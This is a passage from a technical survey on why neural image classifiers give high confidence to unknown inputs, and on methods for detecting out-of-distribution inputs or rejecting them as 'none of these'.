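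By changing individual pixels, the algorithm produced an image of static for each of the ten digits that a digit classifier labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. This took fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence was only about 22%, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second version of the algorithm generated regular patterns instead of changing pixels separately. AlexNet's median confidence in those images reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for natural photos.

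Many of the patterns contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" picture had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" picture had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the algorithm only needs to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything a member of the class would normally have. Many pictures repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly, so the copies counted as extra evidence, as the broom's extra bristles do.

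Pictures for dog and cat breeds got lower confidence, possibly because ImageNet has many such breeds, so a pattern that fits one spaniel breed also fits another and the softmax divides the probability between them. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network may be harder to fool on these classes because it was trained on more photos of cats and dogs.

They also tested whether the pictures depended on one particular network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the pictures evolved for either one, but both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. The most extreme scores were therefore often specific to one network.

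Their main explanation is that these networks learn p(y|x), the probability of a label given a picture, but not p(x), how likely the picture itself is. The network divides the space of possible pictures among its classes, and a class's share can be much larger than the area its training photos occupy. A picture can therefore be far from both the training photos and the boundary with any other class. Bendale and Boult report in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that rejecting low-confidence inputs improves the handling of unknown inputs somewhat but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images, which are designed to get high confidence.

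### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Fooling images come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how common high confidence is away from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, high confidence occurs far from the data in almost every direction.

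The proof covers networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which neurons output zero, everything that remains is multiplication by constants and addition, so the logits are

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where the matrix V has one row of weights per class and a holds the constants. Another pattern of active neurons gives a different V and a. The network has finitely many neurons, so there are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. A function like this is called piecewise affine.

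For any input x, the points αx form a ray from the origin as the number α grows from zero. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can never return. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one.

From then on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is that class's row of V. Each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If class k has the highest rate, its confidence is

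$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\left[\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x \;+\; a_k-a_l\right]}}$$

The expression in square brackets is the lead of class k over class l. Every such lead grows without limit, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows of V in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Even when it holds, two classes can tie for the highest rate in a few exceptional directions. In the four-feature classifier, an input with only fur supports cat and dog equally, so the classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.5, however large the fur value is. But with a fur value of 1 and a whisker value of 0.01, cat leads by 0.02, and multiplying the input by 500 raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to about 0.99995.

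Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax is a common correction for overconfidence, but the confidence still gets close to 1 once the input is scaled further. The theorem doesn't give the amount of scaling needed, so it can't be used to predict the confidence for any particular unknown input.

It also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale a photo indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median multiplier was 8.1. After they cut the values back to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident for 99.9% of the images. Multiplying by 8.1 would put about 88% of the colour values at their maximum, so these valid images would be mostly white.

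Training the network to be uncertain about noise raised the median multiplier to 45.3, but the network could still reach 99.9% confidence. After the pixel values were clipped to the valid range, only 3.4% of the images got more than 95% confidence. Training can therefore reduce the problem within the range of valid images, but it cannot remove it from the unbounded input space in the theorem.

### A classifier that becomes uncertain with distance

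Radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design, behave in the opposite way. They calculate the logit of class k from the distance between the input and each training example x₁ to x_N:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

The coefficient c_ki sets how strongly example i counts for or against class k, and γ sets how quickly the example's influence decreases with distance. When an input is far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

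Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training example, every probability is within ε of 1/K once

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here C is the largest difference between two classes' coefficients, added up over all the examples. With three classes, γ = 1 and C = 10, every probability is within 0.01 of 1/3 at a distance of about 2.4.

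An RBF classifier would therefore become less confident about the broom as its bristles grew, if this moved the broom away from the training photos. However, a probability of a third for each class could also mean that the input is an even mixture of cat, dog and bird. Hein and colleagues say that finding a type of neural network with a similar guarantee is a very important open problem. One could also model p(x) separately, but they cite findings that such models can also assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs.

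### How confident are networks about ordinary unknown pictures?

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on pictures that nobody had altered to fool the network. They trained four networks in the usual way and tested each on its own test set, on other collections and on smoothed noise. Some of the results were:

| Training data | Own test set | Another collection | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
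| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.821 (handwritten characters) | 0.463 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.570 (house numbers) | 0.614 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified about 91% of its own test set correctly with an average confidence of 0.949, so it was slightly overconfident. On images of house numbers, its average confidence was still 0.800, even though every answer was wrong because none of its ten classes is a number.

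All four networks were less confident on average about unknown pictures, so confidence carries some information about whether an input is familiar. But it doesn't reliably measure how different the input is from the training data. The digit network was more confident about handwritten characters than about clothing, at 0.654, and least confident about noise. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about CIFAR-100 photos, at 0.764, although those photos are much more like its training data.

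The noise also contained nothing that looked like the known classes. Half of the pictures were shuffled pixels from training photos and half were random values, all blurred. When the researchers searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the networks' confidence, the average confidence for all four networks rose to 1.000, but the pictures still didn't resemble anything in the training data.

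### The familiarity hypothesis

The overall size of the logits can help show that an input is unknown, but the softmax discards it. The broom gets a higher confidence than the cat, but its top logit is lower, 6 instead of 7, because it has no fur or eyes. The brick wall's top logit is zero. In real networks, the top logit is a fairly good sign of whether an object belongs to a known class.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that this works mainly because unknown objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. In the example, the missing fur and eyes lower the broom's cat logit, while the wooden handle has no effect because the classifier has no feature for it.

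Their first piece of evidence is a count of active features. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, pictures from the six known classes had about ten features with an activity above 1, and pictures from the other four had about six. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the missing features caused the lower logits, or that those features were related to the object in the picture.

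A second experiment addressed both points. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and cars. They used photos with an outline around each object, which let them blur the object without blurring the background. If blurring reduced a feature's activity, they interpreted the feature as responding to the presence of some pattern in the object. If blurring increased its activity, they interpreted it as responding to the absence of a pattern.

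For each photo from a held-out class, they then compared every feature's contribution to the highest logit with its average contribution in photos that really belonged to that class. In the photo with the lowest top logit of all, the four types of feature reduced the logit by these amounts:

| What the feature responds to | Effect on the logit when active | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in the object | Raises it | 6.23 |
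| The absence of a pattern | Lowers it | 1.11 |
| A pattern in the object | Lowers it | 0.13 |
| The absence of a pattern | Raises it | 0.05 |

Most of the reduction came from features that usually support the class but were weak or missing in this photo. Features of this type accounted for nearly all the variation in the logits across the 857 held-out photos. In the photos that were least novel to the network, they contributed more than they normally do in real members of the class, as the bristles do for the broom.

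However, the experiment may underestimate the role of new features. The researchers classified each feature by how it behaved in photos of a known class. If those photos never activate a feature, blurring them doesn't change its activation, so the feature counts as neutral and belongs to none of the four types. An unknown object could activate that feature strongly without affecting any row of the table.

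A negative weight, such as fur's weight for bird, is not always evidence against a class. Dietterich and Guyer note that each feature's weights in their network added up to almost zero across the classes. In that network, a negative weight therefore did lower a class relative to the others.

They also tested whether hiding part of a familiar object makes it look unknown, as the hypothesis predicts. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for separating them from unblurred unknown objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. This is weak support, because a detector that looked for new features might also respond to a blurred object. The hypothesis also predicts that training on additional classes helps by making the features more specific. With 80 extra classes from CIFAR-100, the AUROC for telling ten known classes from ten unknown ones rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the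 score still used only the logits of the ten known classes.

If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object can go unnoticed next to a familiar one. A cat beside a broom still has fur, whiskers and eyes, so the cat logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could easily hide an unknown object by raising the logit of some known class. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that logits are easy to raise, though only for one small network and one dataset.

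### New features that the weights suppress

Some of a network's features may respond to an unknown object but barely affect the winning logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) call this the attenuation hypothesis in *COSTARR*. For each class, a network learns small weights for features that matter only to other classes. These weights help it separate the known classes, but they also suppress evidence that an input is unknown.

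For example, suppose that the four-feature classifier also has a feature for wings, with a weight of 4 for bird and 0 for cat and dog. A flying squirrel has fur, whiskers and eyes, and the skin it glides on might give it a wing value of 1. Its cat logit is 7, the same as the cat's. The network detects wings, which no cat in the training data had, but they don't change the cat logit because their weight for cat is 0.

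Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with Hiera-H, a large image network. They compared 40 photos of one ImageNet class with the unknown photos that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.959 for the known photos and 8.143 for the unknown ones, but the features were visibly different before the network applied its weights. The typical gap in logits between known and unknown photos is probably larger, because this comparison used only the most confident mistakes for one class.

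The hypothesis also helps explain conflicting evidence about familiarity. Dietterich and Guyer found weaker features for unknown objects. But Rabinowitz and colleagues cite earlier work on large networks in which unknown inputs had stronger features than known ones, and they conclude that there is no consistent pattern. A lack of active features therefore can't be the only sign of an unknown input.

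To test whether the suppressed features are useful, they compared each photo's features with the average for the predicted class, before and after multiplying by the weights. They scored each version on a measure that combines correct labels for known photos with rejection of unknown ones (higher is better). The unknown photos came from NINCO, a collection designed to exclude ImageNet's classes:

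| Network | Highest logit only | After weights | Before weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.690 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.775 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.809 |

The features before weighting were clearly important for ResNet-50, but for the two newer networks they added almost nothing to the features after weighting. Most of the newer networks' improvement over the highest logit must therefore have come from comparing the features with the class average rather than adding them up. Rabinowitz and colleagues' complete method, which also uses the logit, scored slightly higher than any of these versions. They regard the results as strong evidence for the hypothesis, but the results for the newer networks support it only weakly.

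Comparing contributions to the cat logit helps distinguish the broom from a cat. The broom's contributions are 0 from fur, 6 from whiskers and 0 from eyes, while the cat's are 3, 2 and 2. The totals, 6 and 7, are similar, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.49, where 1 means identical proportions. The flying squirrel's weighted contributions are identical to the cat's, so its wings show up only in the unweighted features.

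### Features that the network never learned

The rabbit has the same four feature values as the cat, so no calculation based on those values can tell them apart. The rabbit's long ears are in the photo, but the classifier has no feature for them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones.

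Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to detect such cases by looking at the input as well as the features. In one example, rockets are the only normal class. Photos of planes produce features similar to those of rockets, so a detector that only checks for familiar features accepts some planes. They use a type of network whose calculation for each input reduces to a single linear function. They compare that function's weights with the input and treat a poor match as a sign that the input contains something the network can't represent.

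Adding this score to one based on familiar features reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%, but the overall gains were smaller. Across eight benchmarks, AUROC was at most 2.9 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier general-purpose method, and it was slightly lower on one.

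## Can a classifier be made to answer "none of these"?

A classifier can decline an input by comparing a score with a threshold. The oldest such score is the probability of the most likely class, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow wanted to avoid labels that were probably wrong, which is a different problem from recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes.

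### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs C_e and a rejection costs C_r, because a person then has to look at the photo. If the most likely class has probability P, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − P)C_e. Rejection is cheaper when this exceeds C_r, so the rule is

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \max_k p(k\mid x) < 1-t, \qquad t=\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a wrong label is five times as bad as a rejection, the classifier should reject any input whose confidence is below 0.8. It would accept the cat photo, with its confidence of 0.880, and reject the photo with half the face hidden, where cat and dog each get 0.498. Both decisions are sensible, but it would also accept the broom at 0.995. If a wrong label is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and the classifier rejects the cat photo but still accepts the broom.

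Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains that Chow's rule is optimal because it rejects the fewest inputs for a given error rate, assuming that we know the true probabilities and that every input belongs to a listed class. Under these assumptions, the only reason to reject an input is that its class is ambiguous. Dalitz gives the example of software that reads old printed music, which may try to classify each fragment of a broken symbol separately. The class probabilities for a fragment add up to one even though it isn't a symbol.

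Dubuisson and Masson proposed a "distance reject" in 1993 for inputs too far from the training examples to belong to any class. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this novelty rejection and distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, which is for inputs that could belong to more than one class. They point out that more training data doesn't remove ambiguity where the classes overlap. Ambiguity rejection depends on the classifier's output, but a novelty detector can run as a separate filter in front of the classifier because it only has to compare the input with the training data.

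### Scores from the logits

Most OOD detectors for neural networks still start from the classifier's output. The three most common scores are the maximum softmax probability (the confidence), the maximum logit and the energy score:

$$s_{\text{conf}}=\max_k p_k \qquad s_{\text{logit}}=\max_k z_k \qquad s_{\text{energy}}=\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

In each case a higher score means that the input looks more normal. For the four-feature classifier, the scores are:

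| Input | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.880 | 7 | 7.13 |
| Cat with half its face hidden | 0.498 | 5 | 5.70 |
| Broom, whisker value 3 | 0.995 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Broom, whisker value 4 | 0.999 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Rabbit | 0.880 | 7 | 7.13 |
| Brick wall | 0.333 | 0 | 1.10 |

Confidence ranks the first broom above the cat, while the other two scores rank it below. If the bristles are slightly more prominent, the broom gets 8.00 and all three scores fail to rank it below the cat. All three also rank the first broom above the half-hidden cat, and none can separate the rabbit from the cat.

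*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit because confidence works poorly when many classes are similar. A detector based on confidence may reject a photo of a spaniel because the softmax divides the probability among several breeds, even though the network has recognised the dog fairly well. The maximum logit isn't divided this way. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) interprets the maximum logit as a measure of how many attributes of the known classes an input contains, which fits the familiarity hypothesis.

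On ImageNet, the maximum logit reduced the average FPR@95 from 41.3% to 35.8%. However, the average included random noise, which was easy to detect. Among real pictures, the detector still accepted 56% of textures and 59% to 63% of scenes. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the two scores performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 90.08% for confidence and 90.22% for the maximum logit.

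The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define energy as the negative of the score above, so normal inputs should have low energy. The score is always between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus ln K, where K is the number of classes, so it is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates. It is related to confidence by

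$$\ln s_{\text{conf}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$$

For the cat this is 7 − 7.13 = −0.13, the logarithm of 0.880. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful information. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photo and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the two images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

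Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with six sets of OOD pictures. It reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks pictures overall, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell for textures and house numbers.

They also argue that the energy score tracks the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. This can't be true in general, because the training loss for one example is its energy score minus the logit of the correct class, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. If we set the eye weight to zero for all three classes, the four-feature classifier gives the same probabilities for every input, but the cat's energy score falls to 5.13, below the first broom's 6.00. This change would also reduce a common penalty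 on large weights. In the network that Dietterich and Guyer examined, each feature's weights added up to almost zero across the classes, so the network could have little shared evidence like the eyes. The energy score's success on real networks is therefore an experimental finding that doesn't follow from how they are trained.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) combine the maximum logit with several of the next highest, choosing how many to use for each network. They report that this reduces FPR@95 on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone.

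### Distance from known classes

Another approach is to measure how far an input's features are from those of each known class. The Mahalanobis score does this with

$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here h(x) is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little.

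For the four-feature classifier, suppose the average cat has fur, whiskers and eyes at 1 and long snout at 0, the average dog has fur, long snout and eyes at 1 and whiskers at 0, and the average bird has eyes at 1 and the rest at 0. Suppose each feature also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared distance to the nearest class is then 0 for the cat, 24 for the first broom and 44 for the second, so more prominent bristles now make the broom easier to reject. However, the rabbit's squared distance is also 0. The brick wall's is only 4, measured from the average bird, which is the same as the half-hidden cat's, even though the wall ranks last on all three logit scores.

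OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, instead measures the distance between sets of logits and converts it into a probability for an "unknown" class. For each class, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the distances of the images furthest from this average (20 in the main experiments). This gives a function F_k(d), the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for class k.

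For a new image, OpenMax reduces the logits of the ten highest-ranked classes and gives what it removes to the unknown class:

$$\hat z_k = z_k\,(1-r_kF_k(d_k)), \qquad \hat z_0=\sum_k z_k\,r_kF_k(d_k)$$

The weight r_k is largest for the top class and falls with rank. A softmax over all the revised logits, including the unknown class, gives the final probabilities. (The algorithm as printed has 1 − F in place of F, which would leave distant images almost unchanged, so these formulas follow the paper's description in words.)

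The average cat's logits are 7, 5 and 0 for cat, dog and bird, and the first broom's are 6, 0 and 0. The broom is far from the average cat mainly because its dog logit is 0, while a real cat's is high. If F is 0.9 at this distance and OpenMax revises only the top class, with a weight of 1, the cat logit falls to 0.6, the unknown class gets a logit of 5.4, and the probability of "unknown" is about 98%. The second broom is the same distance from the average cat, so OpenMax would reject it too.

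Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photos, 15,000 photos from other classes and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax confidence with the best threshold. Fooling images were relatively easy to reject because the process that creates them raises one class's score without raising the scores of related classes. OpenMax was weaker on unknown classes that closely resembled a known one, such as another kind of shark. It also rejected some correctly labelled photos, and fitting the distribution to more than 20 distances made it reject more of them.

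Combining logits with distances might help, since the brooms and the brick wall show that each catches something the other misses. Li and colleagues tried the simplest combination, adding the Mahalanobis score to the confidence after putting both on the same scale. This detected textures better for some networks, but had no clear advantage on species photos from the iNaturalist collection or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photos from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

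### Training with examples of what doesn't belong

All these detectors use a network that has seen only the known classes. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, also trains it on a collection of other pictures. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\;\ell(f(x),y)\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\;\ell(f(x'),u)$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and u gives every class the same probability. For the four-feature classifier, the target for a photo of a broom would be one third each for cat, dog and bird. Training would then penalise a whisker detector that responds to bristles.

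Liu and colleagues also developed a version for the energy score. It penalises known pictures whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. Both kinds of training had a much larger effect than a change of score. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR@95 over the same six test sets was:

| Training | Score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confidence | 51.0% |
| Ordinary | Energy | 33.0% |
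| Outlier exposure | Confidence | 8.5% |
| Energy training with outliers | Energy | 3.3% |

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, after the researchers had removed the pictures that were also in CIFAR. A collection that varied may well contain pictures similar to those in the test sets. This matters because *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible energy score under this training is

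$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=p(\text{known}\mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{out}}$$

where m_in and m_out are the two energy limits. The only part that depends on the input is p(known | x), the probability that it came from the known pictures rather than from the outliers used in training. The detector is therefore equivalent to an ordinary two-class classifier, and its response to anything unlike both groups depends on how the network generalises.

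Li and colleagues found this limit in practice when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a collection of natural photos. Detection improved for most of the test sets but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photos. Accuracy on the known classes also fell, and it fell by more than 10% on shifted versions of them, such as blurred or noisy pictures. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar pictures may also give low confidence on a blurry picture of a dog. Liu and colleagues, in contrast, report similar accuracy after their training, perhaps partly because they only fine-tuned an existing network for 10 passes through the data, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for 100.

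### Adding an "other" class

A more direct way to get the answer "none of these" is to add it as a class and train the classifier on outliers with that label. Dalitz objected to this in 2009. We can estimate what cats look like from a sample of cats, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything else.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that adding a class for outliers could work better than training a network to have low confidence about them. They tested both methods on points in a plane, with two known classes in separate clusters and training outliers close around each cluster. The network trained for low confidence was still highly confident about many points further away, while the network with the extra class assigned the distant points to that class. Both methods worked when the training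 outliers covered the whole test area. They couldn't guarantee the result for the extra class, and when they used a generator to produce the outliers, those outliers didn't surround the known classes, even in two dimensions.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, supply a guarantee by changing how the network calculates the extra class's logit. They square each feature first:

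$$z_{\text{other}}=\sum_j w_j\,h_j(x)^2+b, \qquad w_j>0$$

The logit for "other" grows with the squares of the features, while the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features. The confidence in an ordinary class can't approach 1, however far an input moves from the data in any fixed direction. For ReLU networks, they also prove that "other" eventually has the highest logit in almost every direction, which removes the high-confidence problem that Hein and colleagues identified.

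With every w_j at 0.5 and b at zero, the example classifier behaves as follows:

| Input | Cat logit | "Other" logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7 | 1.5 | Cat |
| Broom, whisker value 3 | 6 | 4.5 | Cat |
| Broom, whisker value 4 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Broom, whisker value 6 | 12 | 18 | Other |
| Rabbit | 7 | 1.5 | Cat |

The guarantee applies only to inputs that are far enough away, and the first broom is too close. Pixel values also have a maximum, so a real photo may never be far enough. For closer inputs, this method, like the others, relies on training with outliers. Rashid and colleagues add that some networks don't need the guarantee because they contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity and keeps the logits within limits. However, those limits can still allow a confidence of 0.995.

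How well an "other" class handles closer inputs depends on its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. More outlier classes would probably help, since two is very few. But the experiment supports Dalitz's objection, because the network learned what cups and skyscrapers have in common, and hamsters share little of it.

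### Unsure of the label, or unsure that any label fits

Li and colleagues think the problem is more basic than a poor choice of score. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which label applies, not about whether any does, and feature-based scores measure only whether the features are unusual.

Four logit scores were tested on 14 ImageNet networks, with textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown images. The average FPR@95, the share of unknown images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones, was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread). If 100 of 1,000 incoming images were unknown, a detector using confidence would accept 855 known images and about 67 unknown ones. It would reject 45 known images and about 33 unknown ones, so more than half of its roughly 78 rejections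 would be mistakes.

The average combines very different results across test sets. With the maximum logit, the networks accepted about half of the textures but roughly three quarters of the ImageNet-OOD photos. The 95% setting also makes the task harder, because the detector has to accept nearly all the known photos.

A network's features can also fail to separate a new class from the known ones. A network that Li and colleagues trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks was about 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network was never trained to distinguish dogs from cats.

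Even when the useful features exist, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis test with only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from a particular set of unknown pictures. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photos, so choosing the right combinations would require knowing in advance what the unknown inputs would be.

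The evidence from language is weaker. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another accepted at least 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as normal. But SNLI has the same three labels and differs mainly in where its sentences come from. If "out-of-distribution" means that no listed class fits, accepting these examples was correct.

Some researchers use several networks, or a probability distribution over one network's weights, to measure how much the answer depends on chance in training. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the training data grow, even though unknown inputs still exist. They show this for a classifier with fixed features and one trainable layer. The argument is less convincing for whole networks, because unlimited photos of cats, dogs and birds need not determine how a network responds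 to a broom. For instance, often only one of two similar networks was extremely confident about Nguyen and colleagues' fooling pictures.

Modelling the inputs directly has a similar mismatch, because a generative model can estimate p(x), how probable a picture is among the known ones, but detection also depends on how probable it is among the unknown ones. If known values centre on 0 and unknown values on 2, both with the same spread, the most accurate model of the known values has its peak at 0. It assigns a known value of −2 the same probability as an unknown value of 2. A less accurate model with its peak far below zero would assign higher probabilities to lower values and separate the groups better. Li and colleagues also found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting textures but reasonably well on iNaturalist.

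### Is the remaining error irreducible?

Larger networks with broader training learn more features, so they should have fewer failures of this kind. Li and colleagues tested this with an "oracle", a classifier trained on the network's features for both ImageNet and the unknown pictures, an advantage no real detector has. With the largest network, trained on pictures from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible and conclude that no detector using these features could remove it.

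The experiment doesn't establish this, because the oracle was linear. It could only compute a weighted sum of the features and apply a threshold. Suppose a network has a single feature, with cats at −1, dogs at +1 and unknown animals at 0. Any linear score ranks one of the known classes above the unknown animals and the other below, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that measures the distance from zero would separate the known classes from the unknown animals perfectly. The Mahalanobis score is also nonlinear, since it uses the distance to the nearest class, so the linear oracle is not an upper limit even for methods in the same study.

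Li and colleagues report that none of the six methods they compared beat the oracle in these tests. The existing detectors therefore left useful information in the features unused, but a non-linear oracle might have found more. The features also came from the last hidden layer, and information the network discarded by that point may remain in earlier layers or in the picture itself. This is why Sivaprasad and Fritz compare the input with what the network represents.

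Some errors are still unavoidable when two inputs have exactly the same features, like the rabbit and the cat. How often this happens in large networks is an open question, and the linear oracle gives only a rough estimate. An error of 5 points would matter in practice, since a detector with an AUROC of about 95% can still accept many unknown inputs.

### Broader training and class names as text

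Classifiers that are more accurate on their own classes also tend to be better at recognising unknown ones, as Vaze and colleagues argued in 2022. Across 54 ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and the AUROC of confidence, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, the results varied more and depended on the earlier training data.

The largest improvement on ImageNet-OOD came from networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. But ImageNet-OOD's photos come from that collection, so these networks had already seen the classes meant to be unknown. The result is therefore poor evidence about new objects, but better evidence for training the network on many more classes than the final classifier will use, as a practical remedy. A network that has learned to recognise rabbits has features for long ears, even if "rabbit" isn't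 on the final list.

Models that accept class names as text also let us extend the list. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches each written name. Suppose it scores the rabbit photo 7 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for "bird". If we add "rabbit" and it scores 9, the softmax gives "rabbit" about 87% of the probability, and the program can report that none of the original three classes fits. This requires no new photos or retraining. Multimodal language models also let users include "none of these" in the question, although the model can still choose the wrong answer.

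Li and colleagues' results don't settle how well this works, because the CLIP-trained networks among their 54 had been fine-tuned as ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Their argument is also about classifiers that have seen only the listed classes, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that has learned from captions about almost everything. The experiment with cups and skyscrapers is still relevant, because extra names help only if one of them matches the unknown object better than "cat" does. Writing down thousands of names is much easier than collecting photos for them, but an object missing from both the names and the model's training can still get the wrong label.

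## What do explanations show when no class fits the input?

Contrastive explanations leave out the evidence that classes share. This makes the explanation for a photo of a cat shorter and usually more helpful, but when a classifier labels a photo of a broom "cat", readers may need the omitted evidence to see that the label is wrong.

### Evidence that all the classes share

Suppose that a feature of the input adds the same amount c to every logit. The c drops out of the softmax, and also out of the difference between any two logits:

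$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k, \qquad (z_t+c)-(z_s+c)=z_t-z_s$$

A contrastive attribution therefore gives this feature zero. Weighted contrast, for example, subtracts an average of the other classes' attributions, and here that average is also c. Mean and max contrast give zero for the same reason. The result holds for any function of the input, linear or not, that a network adds to every logit, as long as the attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions.

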